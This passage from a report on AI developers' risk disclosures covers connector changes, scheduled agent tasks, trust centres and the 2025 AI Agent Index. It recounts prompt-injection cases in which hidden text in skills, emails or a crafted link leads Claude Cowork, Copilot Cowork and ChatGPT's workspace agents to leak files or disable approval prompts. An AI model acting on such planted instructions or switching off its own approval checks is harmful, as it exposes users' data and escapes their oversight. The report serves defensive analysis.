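If the assessment is roughly right, it matters most for companies that have approved Claude under particular terms. The other service may keep the data, train on it or process it in another country. Antipov (2026), in *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?*, notes that Anthropic warns customers about this. Connected services handle data on their own systems and under their own rules, and a customer's choice of region for Claude doesn't apply to them. A vendor can also switch its AI supplier without changing the connector, so the switch wouldn't appear even in a complete record of tool changes.

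### What happens now when a tool changes

OpenAI has since stopped locking published tools. An earlier version of its guide, *Submit plugins*, required a new version and a new review for any change to a tool. Under the current rules, OpenAI scans published servers daily and allows changes that pass automated checks. The table is based on OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*.

| What the developer changes | When it reaches users |
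|---|---|
| Adds a tool | After automated checks |
| Changes a tool's description, inputs or labels | After automated checks; the old definition stays live until then |
| Deletes a tool | At the next scan |
| Changes the instructions for the whole server | After automated checks |
| Updates the content of an existing interface | On deployment, though ChatGPT may show the old content for up to an hour |
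| Changes the server's code or the results it returns | Immediately |
| Moves the server to another domain | Only by publishing a new plugin |

Daily scans would stop a simple version of Invariant Labs' rug pull, because the swapped description would have to pass OpenAI's checks first. OpenAI gives no error rate for these checks, so it is unknown how often harmful descriptions pass. Under the rules, the operator also still controls everything the tool does after ChatGPT calls it, since OpenAI keeps the tool's definition but has no copy of the server's code.

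In June 2026 OpenAI also gave users approval settings for apps. A user who chose to be asked before every change would still get a prompt before a formerly read-only connector ran its new write tool.

Anthropic promises initial and ongoing reviews of listed connectors in its policy but gives no schedule. It advises users to watch for unexpected changes in how tools behave, which is difficult when a connector changes as quickly as Miro's, which gained 26 tools in six weeks. Claude handles a change of server address more cautiously. Existing users stay on the old address until they remove the connector, add it again and sign in again. Until then, Claude lists their connection as "Custom", the label it uses for connectors Anthropic hasn't reviewed.

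Both companies can remove a connector from their directories at any time. Neither PromptArmor's post nor Antipov's report includes a response from OpenAI or Anthropic to the findings.

### What a launch document could cover

OpenAI's launch documents could have described the parts of the system that OpenAI controls, including what reviewers check, which actions need the user's approval, and what happens when a developer changes a tool. They could not have listed the risks of the 1,933 connectors in ChatGPT at the end of June 2026, because OpenAI launched with seven partners. OpenAI could also have tested its review process by submitting deliberately harmful apps and updates, then published how many got through. The results would have stayed useful as the catalogue changed, as long as OpenAI repeated the test whenever it changed the process. The move from a lock to automated approval would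 have been an obvious time to do so.

The changes themselves need a different kind of record, and the easiest to produce is a public change log for each connector, with dates and the old and new wording of every tool description. PromptArmor evidently managed to collect this information from outside, so the companies could publish it with little effort. Few individuals would read it, but administrators and researchers would. OpenAI's earlier rule required developers to write release notes describing what changed in each new version. Changes that now pass through the daily scan need no new version, so developers no longer have to write release notes for them.

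A change notice would give the affected user the same information. MCP's own notice is reliable only if the server reports its changes accurately, so the assistant's developer would have to detect changes and tell the user. OpenAI's scans already detect such changes.

Renewed consent is stronger, because the new tool would not work until the user agreed. But asking after every change would soon produce consent fatigue. If connectors change at the rate PromptArmor found, someone with ten connectors could expect three or four to change every six weeks, some of them many times. Assistants could instead ask again only when a read-only connector gains a write tool, a tool's label changes from read-only to write, or a connector requests new scopes. That would have covered at most 119 of the listed changes across both catalogues. It would have missed Google Drive's connector, which could already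 write and went from 9 destructive tools to 16, so new destructive tools should also require renewed consent.

Version pinning keeps a connector as it was when the user approved it. OpenAI's old lock did this for tool definitions, and developers disliked it. In the forum thread *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez could not get a small edit to one description to appear in ChatGPT. Others said they had to keep an old version of the server working while a new one waited for approval. Pinning can delay security fixes as well as harmful changes. For a remote server, it locks only the tool's description, because the code runs on the developer's machines. A company that needs the tool's behaviour to stay the same would have to run the server itself.

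## 2025 to 2026: scheduled tasks and assistants that start work themselves

An approval card protects users only when they are there to read it. On 14 January 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT scheduled tasks, which let it start work at a set time without a new request. Over the next 18 months OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft expanded this kind of feature from reminders to recurring work in people's mailboxes, files and chat channels.

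### Reminders and briefings in 2025

ChatGPT's first scheduled tasks stored a prompt and ran it later. In *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*, Willison (2025) described asking for a reminder and receiving it by email. Crouse (2025) reported in *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance* that OpenAI also suggested using tasks for weekly news briefings and daily weather reports. The beta limited each user to ten active tasks and did not allow file uploads, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Scheduled Tasks in ChatGPT*. Tasks could not watch a website continuously, and users had to approve any task that ChatGPT suggested, according to Data Phoenix's *The new Tasks beta lets ChatGPT users schedule reminders and recurring actions*.

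Mistakes did little harm. Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day* describes a coffee-break reminder that ChatGPT sent 12 hours off, at 3 am. A news briefing drew on pages written by strangers, so a hidden instruction in one of them might have distorted it, but only the user received the briefing.

Google gave scheduled tasks access to the inbox on 6 June 2025. Citron (2025) told paying subscribers in *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* that they could wake up to a summary of their calendar and unread emails. Strangers could now use an email or calendar invitation to put text into a task that ran every morning. Google had known since February about the calendar and email attacks that Nassi and colleagues found, but it is unclear whether all its defences were running by 6 June. Many of those attacks needed a reply from the user, so reading the summary would not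 have triggered them.

Android Authority (2025) reported that Gemini users could have up to ten scheduled actions. Gemini switched on each action as soon as a user asked for it and showed a pause button, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out Scheduled Actions on Android*.

OpenAI introduced Pulse on 25 September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers on mobile. *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how ChatGPT did research each night, based on its memory of the user, their chat history and their feedback, and presented the results as cards the next day. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. Unlike a scheduled task, for which the user writes the prompt, Pulse let the model choose what to work on, so a false memory could in principle have steered its research every night.

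OpenAI has since decided to retire Pulse in favour of scheduled tasks. Its help page *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that people find proactive features most useful when they can steer them, and doesn't mention security. ChatGPT still creates some tasks unprompted. *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that connecting a financial account may add a weekly finance update that the user never requested.

### Recurring work in connected apps in 2026

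Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, in January 2026 and added scheduled tasks later. The Decoder's *Claude's Cowork desktop app now runs scheduled tasks* mentions morning briefings, weekly spreadsheet updates and Friday presentations. At first the user's computer had to stay awake for these tasks to run, according to TechRadar's *Claude Cowork can now handle all your recurring work tasks*. By 9 July, scheduled tasks ran in the cloud with the laptop closed but could not work on local files, according to AI blew my mind's *Claude Cowork* (2026).

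Microsoft's Copilot Cowork shares the name and relies mainly on Anthropic's models, but works inside Microsoft 365. PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), a guide for administrators, describes it as a preview in May 2026. On 22 April, OpenAI announced workspace agents in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026). A team builds an agent once and then shares it, and the agent can run on a schedule or pick up requests in Slack. On 9 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent that can stay with a project for hours.

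| Product | What it can read | What it can change or send |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Files, email, Slack messages, websites | Creates and edits files, fills in web forms |
| Copilot Cowork | Nearly everything the user can open in Microsoft 365 | Sends email and Teams messages, changes meetings and files |
| Workspace agents | Connected apps, files, saved memories | Sends email, edits spreadsheets, adds calendar events |
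| ChatGPT Work | Connected apps, websites and, on desktop, local files | Updates documents, shares changes with colleagues, operates the user's computer |

By 2026, scheduled tasks had moved well beyond the first reminders. In *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), OpenAI suggests a ChatGPT Work task that turns new Teams and Slack messages into updated documents or slides, then tells the team about important changes. Willison called ChatGPT Work "extraordinarily confusing and very powerful" and tags his notes on it "lethal-trifecta".

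ChatGPT users on Plus and higher plans can now create tasks that run when a new email arrives in Gmail, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed change to code), as well as tasks that run on a schedule. OpenAI caps a user's event-triggered tasks at a combined 30 runs an hour and 720 a day. Scheduled tasks can run at most once an hour.

### What changes when nobody is watching

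A scheduled reminder only repeats the user's own words to the user, but a scheduled task that reads the inbox every morning and answers routine messages has all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send information out. A customer may read the assistant's reply before the user knows it was sent.

In an ordinary conversation, the user might notice something odd in a draft and stop, but in an unattended run the model's output from each step feeds into the next, and the user sees a report at the end. A prompt injection can also keep signs of the attack out of that report, as attackers had to do to succeed in the 2026 public competition.

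Users can approve a scheduled task's actions before it runs or during the run. If an action in a ChatGPT task needs approval, the task pauses until the user reviews it. Pausing is safer, because a user who approves actions in advance can't know what messages will have arrived by the time the task runs. But someone who schedules work overnight wants it finished by morning, which gives them a reason to approve actions in advance anyway. ChatGPT's connected apps offer "Allow all actions" in some cases, and Copilot Cowork offers "Don't ask again" for sending email, posting to Teams and deleting files. PromptArmor advises companies to forbid the Copilot Cowork option.

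Schedules also help an attacker with timing. In Radware's demonstrations, an attacker had to wait until the victim asked ChatGPT about their email. If a task reads new mail every morning, the wait is at most a day. If a task runs whenever mail arrives, the attacker's own message starts it, and the attacker can keep trying with new wording. Users can remove most of this advantage by limiting such a task to certain senders or subjects.

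A planted instruction can persist across runs. Copilot Cowork automatically loads skills from a folder in the user's OneDrive, so one malicious file can affect every later session. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from earlier runs. Users can also share a task through a link, and anyone who schedules a copy gives another person's instructions access to their connected apps. Recipients can read the instructions first, so an attack would be harder to hide there than in a document.

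Repetition also makes ordinary mistakes worse. One of OpenAI's workspace agents pulls data every Friday, writes a summary and shares a report with the team. If it took a figure from the wrong column, colleagues would receive the same error each week until someone checked the source.

### The Claude Cowork leak of January 2026

Two days after Anthropic released Cowork, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how it could leak a user's documents. In the demonstration, the user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property files and adds a skill found online. Hidden text in the skill makes Cowork upload a loan estimate to the attacker's Anthropic account without asking for approval.

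Anthropic had allowed Cowork's code to connect only to a short list of outside addresses. The list included Anthropic's own service, where anyone can open an account. Rehberger had already reported this route in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the problem but had not fixed it when it launched Cowork.

PromptArmor ran the main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a smaller model. It also got the more resistant Opus 4.5 to leak customer records, in a different scenario involving a software developer. The leak didn't depend on scheduled tasks, which Anthropic added later. The user's presence didn't prevent it, because Cowork never asked for permission.

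Anthropic responded by updating the virtual machine (a sealed environment) in which Cowork runs code, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Microsoft told users that Copilot Cowork asks permission before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that Copilot Cowork sent messages to the active user without asking permission, and that users had no setting to change this.

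Willison noted that images in such messages can leak download links for the user's files. In the demonstration, a malicious skill made Copilot Cowork put the links in a Teams message, and the attacker received them when the user opened the message. Copilot Cowork's record of the task did not show the message's contents.

The attack worked in all five trials. That is a small sample, but PromptArmor also found that the user's exact wording made no difference as long as the model used the skill. The more advanced Opus 4.7 model, when PromptArmor selected it directly, leaked more documents than the automatic setting did because it searched more thoroughly for recent work.

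In the demonstration, the user asks for a recap of the week. PromptArmor argues that people would naturally schedule such a request, which would let the attack recur with nobody there to stop it. It did not report testing a scheduled run. The user would also still have to open the message, though people routinely open messages from their own assistant.

PromptArmor presented this as a risk of the product's design, not a specific bug. It is unclear whether Microsoft has removed the exception. Administrators can block downloads from sensitive sites, but this also stops employees from downloading, printing or syncing those files. On 24 June 2026, PromptArmor reported a separate flaw that let an attacker's server keep sending commands to Copilot Cowork's sandbox after the user clicked the stop button. Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

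### A workspace agent that took orders by email

The clearest evidence on scheduling comes from AgentForger, an attack on ChatGPT's workspace agents. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes how an employee who clicked a link to ChatGPT could unknowingly create an agent that worked for an attacker.

The link contained instructions, and OpenAI's agent builder ran them as if the employee had typed them. The builder created an agent, connected it to apps the employee had already authorised, set every approval to "Never ask", and published it. It also created twelve hourly schedules, staggered so that the agent ran every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked the employee's inbox for emails from the attacker, carried out the tasks they contained and emailed back the results.

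The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* lists what Zenity's test agent found, including a board presentation that mentioned planned layoffs, employees' pay and a database password. The agent also sent colleagues a Teams message in the employee's name with a link to a fake login page.

The schedule gave the attacker repeated runs instead of one, so they could read the first results and decide what to ask for next without the employee opening ChatGPT again. The approval settings failed because the instruction that created the agent could also change them. OpenAI could have prevented this by letting only a person using the settings page turn off approval.

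Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June. OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the part of the link that carried instructions, more than six weeks before Zenity published its findings. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports no evidence of abuse. The attack required the victim to be logged in, with access to workspace agents and at least one connected app. Zenity sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming demonstrations, but the speed of OpenAI's fix suggests the company considered the flaw serious.

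### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic gave the frankest warning. It told users that Cowork was a preview with "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access", and advised them to keep sensitive files away from it and watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected that ordinary users can't be expected to recognise such actions. The advice about sensitive files also conflicted with Anthropic's suggestion that people use Cowork to organise their desktops, where such files are likely to be. None of the warnings that PromptArmor quotes mentions the upload route that Anthropic already knew about.

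In its "Limitations" section for Pulse, OpenAI warned only that suggestions may be unhelpful, such as tips for a project the user has finished. For workspace agents, OpenAI wrote one sentence on prompt injection, saying that built-in safeguards help agents follow the user's instructions when they encounter misleading outside content. AgentForger fell outside what those safeguards address, because the builder treated the attacker's text as the user's own.

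The ChatGPT Work post has a section on security for organisations, although individual Pro subscribers got the product on the same day. It describes administrators' controls and "auto-review", in which OpenAI's models check important actions in connected tools before they happen. This is a sensible substitute for an absent user, but the post doesn't report how often it misses a harmful action.

The table applies the four-part test to each launch. For Copilot Cowork, it uses Microsoft's statements as PromptArmor quoted them in May 2026, because the date of the first preview is not established.

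| Launch | Names the feature | Describes the risks | Reports testing | Says what risk remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT tasks, January 2025 | Yes | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini scheduled actions, June 2025 | Yes | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Pulse, September 2025 | Yes | Only poor suggestions and harmful content | Only students' feedback on usefulness | In part: some suggestions will be wrong |
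| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Yes | Yes, including prompt injection | Not established | In part: advice to keep sensitive files away |
| Copilot Cowork, by May 2026 | Yes | In part: skills that Microsoft has not checked | Not established | Not established |
| Workspace agents, April 2026 | Yes | One sentence on prompt injection | No | No |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Yes | In part: unauthorised sharing of data | No | No |

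Anthropic's warning covered Cowork as it was in January, before it could schedule tasks. Anthropic's help pages now include *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* and an article on using Cowork safely. It is unclear whether Anthropic warned about unattended runs on the day it added them.

### Whether the limits kept the risk low

Developers can reasonably say that they started small. OpenAI capped the number of tasks, Pulse and Google's scheduled actions prepared information for the user to read, and tasks in ChatGPT now stop when they need approval. This defence is convincing for the first ChatGPT tasks. An assistant that emails a weather report holds little worth stealing and cannot act on a connected account, so a full risk report would have had little to cover.

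It is less convincing for Gemini's scheduled actions and Pulse. Read access is enough to leak data, as ShadowLeak showed the same month that OpenAI introduced Pulse. Pulse's nightly research used a user's private chats and, for those who connected Gmail, messages from strangers. If the research also opened web pages, as its travel and restaurant suggestions imply, Pulse had all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Running once a night limits repeated errors but does little against theft, which needs only one successful run. Keeping Gmail and Calendar off by default was a stronger protection, because it kept out strangers' emails and invitations unless the user turned them on.

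Limits on how often tasks run also became less meaningful in 2026. AgentForger's agent ran 288 times a day on hourly schedules, and a ChatGPT user's event-triggered tasks can together run 720 times. Confirmation prompts protect an unattended task only if the task stops and waits for approval. Copilot Cowork skipped the prompt for messages to its own user, and AgentForger turned the prompts off.

Gemini's scheduled actions brought the first notable increase in risk in June 2025, because they exposed an unattended assistant to strangers' messages. The larger change came in the first half of 2026, when Claude Cowork's scheduled tasks and ChatGPT's workspace agents could read from connected apps and then change files or send messages while the user was away. As far as the record shows, neither 2026 launch came with published test results for unattended runs.

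Event triggers raised the risk again, because outsiders could now start a task. Administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces have to enable event-triggered tasks before members can create them, and OpenAI tells healthcare customers not to use them with patient information. Plus and Pro subscribers can create them after connecting Gmail, and have to decide for themselves whose messages may trigger a task.

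## Trust centres and admin guides in place of feature risk reports

A company that buys ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot for its staff receives documents that individual subscribers seldom see. These include reports from outside auditors, contracts, and guides that help administrators decide which features staff may use. Most of the launch posts described so far contained no test results, so a cautious customer had to rely mainly on these documents.

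### Certificates, contracts and settings

A SOC 2 report gives an independent auditor's findings on a supplier's controls, the procedures and technical measures that protect customers' data. A Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a set period. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* lists one for January to June 2025 and another for July 2025 to June 2026.

An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that a company's information security management system, its process for finding and handling security risks, meets an international standard. Related standards add requirements for cloud services (ISO 27017), personal data in public clouds (ISO 27018) and privacy management (ISO 27701). Anthropic also has a certificate for ISO 42001, the standard on managing AI, from the certification body Schellman.

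A data-processing addendum is a contract that sets out how a supplier handles a customer's data. A subprocessor list names the other companies that handle the data for the supplier. StackPosture, a website that tracks suppliers' security documents, reports 18 subprocessors for Anthropic on its page *Anthropic*.

| Document | What it attests | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | An auditor's findings on the supplier's controls over a set period | Customers, under a confidentiality agreement for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to StackPosture |
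| ISO 27001 certificate | The supplier's security management meets the standard for named products | Anyone, in OpenAI's case |
| Data-processing addendum | The supplier's contractual promises about customer data | Customers who sign it |
| Subprocessor list | Which other companies handle the data, for what purpose and where | Anyone, in Anthropic's case |
| Admin guide | Nothing independently; it explains what an administrator can allow or block | Usually anyone |
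| Audit log | Which requests the assistant or connector made, and for whom | The customer's administrators |
| Help page | Nothing independently; it gives the supplier's own advice | Anyone |

Certificates apply to whole products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ten business and government products and has no row for the Free, Plus or Pro plans, or for memory, connectors or scheduled tasks. A feature added to ChatGPT Enterprise is therefore part of a certified product from its first day, whether or not an auditor has looked at it. Anthropic also limits its main list of certificates to commercial products, such as Claude for Work, and refers consumers to a separate page.

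Subprocessor lists have a similar gap because they leave out any AI service that a connector's developer uses. PromptArmor flagged 5 of the 20 tools in the connector for Box, a file-storage service, because they use Box's own AI to read the customer's documents and answer questions.

### OpenAI's connector announcement

On 25 September 2025, OpenAI announced new email and calendar connectors in the same post as ISO certificates from Schellman and a SOC 2 report expanded to cover security, confidentiality, availability and privacy. A reader could easily take the certificates as evidence that the connectors were safe.

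| Question | What a customer could learn from the post |
|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | OpenAI, which encrypts it and does not train on business data by default |
| Who can switch a connector on? | Administrators control access; connectors start off for Enterprise and Edu |
| What can an employee reach through ChatGPT? | Only what that employee could already open |
| Has an outsider checked OpenAI's security? | Yes, for the controls and products the certificates cover |
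| How often does a hostile email take over the assistant? | Nothing |
| Where could the assistant then send the data? | Nothing |

OpenAI also let administrators reject requests from unapproved internet addresses, even when the person had a valid login. This helps against a stolen password but would do little against prompt injection, because the employee makes the original request from an approved address, and Radware's ShadowLeak attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's own servers.

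The SOC 2 report that matches OpenAI's description covers January to June 2025, a period that ended almost three months before the connectors became generally available. Customers could not read an auditor's findings on the next 12 months until after June 2026.

Radware reported ShadowLeak to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, within the first audit period. The audit could still have been accurate, because OpenAI could have followed all its procedures for access and incident handling while deep research acted on instructions in a malicious email.

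OpenAI may have had relevant outside tests. Its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says independent third parties regularly audit the company's infrastructure, including through red-team assessments. It doesn't give results or say whether the assessors tried to hijack the assistant through a connected mailbox.

### How plainly each company describes the risk

Microsoft was frankest in its July 2025 security post, where it wrote that an attack could lead to theft of the user's data or "performing unintended actions using the user's credentials". It was less direct in the document meant to explain Copilot to business customers. On 17 February 2026, it replaced its transparency note for Microsoft 365 Copilot with an application card covering how the product works, its limitations and how Microsoft tested it. The limitations in the February edition include the need for an internet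 connection but not the risk of hidden instructions in email.

Microsoft (2026) gave consumers a clearer warning in its August transparency note for individuals, writing that agents may "be deceived by malicious hidden instructions" and advising users to monitor results closely. The warning comes at the end of a long list of limitations, after the advice about internet access.

Google warns on its help page for Workspace administrators that malicious prompts might ask the assistant to "share personal information, or perform unauthorized tasks". According to the page, if Gemini detects a malicious email among several, it leaves that email out of its summary and tells the user that it excluded some content for security reasons. Google doesn't explain there what happens when Gemini fails to detect one, which is the case an administrator most needs to plan for.

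Google was more candid on its public blog, where Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." An administrator who read only the help page would not see this.

Anthropic is the most explicit of the three. Its *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that if Claude reads a malicious instruction partway through a task, "it could act on those instructions before you notice". It says the chances of an attack are "still non-zero" despite Anthropic's safeguards, and advises users not to schedule tasks that open sensitive files, send messages or make purchases.

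Anthropic notes on the same page that its network restrictions for Cowork do not apply to Claude's web tools or to MCP servers, so an administrator who limits outside connections has not blocked every way to send data out. Anthropic also tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including in scheduled tasks.

### Test results

Microsoft's February application card lists "indirect jailbreak", apparently its term for indirect prompt injection, among its tests. Microsoft used adversarial prompts, automated classifiers, models as judges and some manual testing, all with Copilot's safeguards switched on. It doesn't give a success rate, so customers learn only that it tested for the problem. Its consumer note describes testing before release and after product changes, also without figures.

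Google's tests come closer to what a feature risk report would need. According to Gavish, Google simulates attacks against several Workspace apps, including Gmail and Docs, and compares the results with and without a given defence. Google must have success rates for individual products, but the post includes none. The only percentage it includes is a 75% boost to Google's generation of synthetic attack data.

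The test findings in Anthropic's security guide for its Microsoft 365 connector concern sign-in rules. Anthropic found, for example, that a rule limiting access to a company's own network blocks the connector for every employee, because the requests come from Anthropic's servers. Such findings help administrators and show that a help page can include test results, though this one doesn't report how often an email hijacks Claude.

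The clearest exception is a launch post. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in one evaluation succeeded against three of Anthropic's newer models, even without the extra classifiers. Anthropic first developed that evaluation for the browser pilot, so the result may be less informative about newer attacks. Customers choosing permissions would benefit from having such results in the admin guide as well.

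None of the certificates meets any part of the four-part test, since they don't describe a feature's risks. Anthropic's Cowork page meets three of the requirements because it names the feature, describes the risks and says that some risk remains. But the page is undated, so it can't show what Anthropic told users when Cowork launched.

### What administrators can do with these documents

The best argument for trust centres and admin guides is that they help administrators limit damage. Even with an accurate attack success rate, an administrator wouldn't know which permission to remove. In its Microsoft 365 guide, Anthropic explains that revoking the Mail.Read permission in Microsoft's account-management system blocks Claude from reading Outlook. Revoking three other permissions stops Claude from sending Teams messages but still lets it read them.

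These limits are deterministic defences. The guide also describes restrictions built into the connector, such as preventing Claude from sending or forwarding messages with attachments. This makes it harder to steal whole files, although an attacker could still ask Claude to copy the files' text into an email.

Audit logs help after something goes wrong. Microsoft records the time, user, operation and resource for every request the connector makes in a company's Microsoft 365 account. An investigator could see that Claude opened a confidential file, but the log entry alone wouldn't show whether the employee wanted the file or a hidden instruction had triggered the request.

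Admin guides can also stay more current than a report written for launch day. Anthropic's guide covers write tools for Teams that the company introduced in September 2026, including their different defaults for older and newer customers. Anthropic plans to replace its default block on some of those tools with an approval prompt on or after 9 December 2026. An administrator who knows this can act before the change to keep a tool blocked.

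A warning in these documents can lead a customer to reject a feature, even without attack figures. In February 2026, Syracuse University explained in *Claude Cowork — Overview and Security Considerations* that it had disabled Cowork for everyone in its Claude Enterprise account, mainly because Anthropic's audit logs did not include Cowork activity. The university quoted Anthropic's advice to customers who need audit trails: "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

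Outside audits matter as well, because most customers can't inspect OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers. A SOC 2 report may reveal weak access controls that would never appear in a prompt injection test. For a hospital or bank, those controls could matter as much as the assistant's behaviour.

### Who is left without protection

Individual subscribers have no administrator to use the guides for them. People on Anthropic's Free, Pro and Max plans can connect a personal Outlook account, and the connector's write tools are available immediately. Claude normally asks before sending an email, but the user can choose "Always allow" for the sending tools. The temporary limit that Anthropic placed on many business customers does not apply to these users.

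Personal accounts have fewer tools. For example, Claude cannot create inbox rules or send Teams messages through them. OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" labels, introduced in 2026, put some warnings where people without an administrator will see them.

If a confidentiality agreement bars researchers from quoting SOC 2 reports, they can't openly compare companies' findings. Companies have good reason to restrict these reports, which may contain details that would help an attacker, and StackPosture reports that OpenAI also publishes a SOC 3 report.

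Missing dates make it hard to tell what users knew at launch. In May 2025, Anthropic advised people who connected outside MCP servers to take precautions "to isolate Claude from sensitive data". An October copy of the page, then titled *Getting started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, was dated only "Updated this week". The current version, *Get started with custom connectors using remote MCP*, omits the isolation advice but still warns about hidden instructions and unexpected changes to tools.

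Microsoft does better by dating its consumer notes. It followed the August edition with one dated 10 November (Microsoft, 2026), but a reader would need a copy of the earlier one to see what had changed.

### Advice written by customers

Some organisations turn these documents into rules for their own users. Carnegie Mellon University's *Use ChatGPT Edu Connectors* has a checklist that tells people to switch off the automatic use of Gmail, name the source and action in each request, revoke a connector's access after sensitive work, and stop chatting if ChatGPT behaves unexpectedly.

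The university warns that prompt injection can affect deep research and repeats OpenAI's assurances about red-teaming and training without giving figures. It can decide how much risk to accept on campus, but its advice includes no independent measure of how well the safeguards work.

Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* also follows Anthropic's help page closely. It tells users to connect only the folders Claude needs, begin with low-risk scheduled tasks and review the results after each run. Such guidance may reach people who would never look up Anthropic's help pages, but it is likely to repeat any gaps in them.

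Customer advice can also fail to address the risk. Carnegie Mellon recommends clearing browser history after working with sensitive material, which may protect someone who shares a computer but won't remove data that ChatGPT has already sent elsewhere. Avoiding unknown sources is better advice, but it is hard to follow when the assistant chooses which emails to read.

The university's page also says that connectors can't compose an email in Gmail, but ChatGPT can now send email through Gmail where the plan and administrator allow it. Since the page has no date, a student can't tell whether Carnegie Mellon has disabled that action or hasn't updated its advice.

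## Does a model's system card cover the features built on it? The 2025 AI Agent Index and the dispute

Customers who find no attack figures in a trust centre or admin guide can still read the system card of the model behind the product. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models at length and publish many of the results. People disagree about whether those results cover what developers build around a model, such as memory, connectors and scheduled tasks. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by a group of academics, measures how much developers disclose about the products themselves.

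### How the researchers compiled the Index

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 AI agents, using public information available up to 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates suggested by AI research tools and kept those that could carry out most of a task without supervision, change things outside the chat, and work for general purposes with little setup. Each product also needed a sign of influence, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat products (including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

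The researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in total. The fields include price, memory design and approval rules. Eight concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing, the risks evaluated, safety results, third-party testing, benchmarks, bug bounties and known incidents.

Seven of the researchers divided the work by topic, so one person answered each question for all the products. A colleague reviewed each entry, and the group settled 37 disagreements by discussion. They then had GPT-5.2 search the web for errors and checked its suggestions by hand. Companies had four weeks to correct the drafts. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% of the companies responded, but the researchers received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 products.

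The researchers did not test any product. They wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something didn't exist. "None found" therefore means only that they found nothing public, and the developer may have run tests without publishing them.

### What the Index found

| Finding | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Has a system card specific to the agent | 4 |
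| Developer discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Developer reports capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Has a bug bounty or a process for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |

The four products with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Overall, the researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%).

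Some of the Index's counts differ between editions. In February 2026 the University of Cambridge reported 198 empty fields out of 1,350 and five agents with known security incidents or concerns. The AI Agent Index website now lists 227 empty fields, as does the paper Staufer and colleagues prepared for a June 2026 conference. They also count eight agents with incidents or concerns. In February, browser agents had the largest share of missing safety information, at 64%, but enterprise platforms now do, at 66%. The findings on system cards, internal safety results and third-party testing did not change.

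The count of four cards is generous, since the researchers write elsewhere in the paper that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have a dedicated card. Their entry for Claude Code cites the Opus 4.5 card for the risks evaluated, the safety results and the third-party tests, and Anthropic describes that card as an evaluation of a large language model. Under the researchers' own instructions, tests of a model alone don't count as tests of an agent unless the developer puts them in context. The Opus 4.5 card has a section on the misuse of agents, which may be why they accepted it. Claude Code was also the only product with information in all eight safety fields, so the best score in the Index depends partly on a model's card.

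The Index scores whole products, not single features. ChatGPT has one entry for a chatbot that includes memory, connectors, apps and scheduled tasks, although ChatGPT Agent and the Atlas browser have separate entries. The Index records what kind of memory a product has and whether it supports MCP, but not whether the developer tested either. A developer could fill in every safety field without publishing anything about memory. The researchers also focused on platforms that customers can customise more freely than Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product with the EchoLeak flaw. The Index is therefore good evidence that developers disclose little about agents in general, but it can't show whether a particular feature shipped without documentation.

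### The argument for relying on the model's card

Developers seldom argue outright that a model's card is enough. The case for that view comes mostly from their practice and from remarks in their documents.

One argument is that a hidden instruction works only if the model follows it, so a more resistant model makes every feature built on it safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls model alignment "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an extra layer. The Index offers some support for this argument, since nearly all 30 products run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could simplify evaluation, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.

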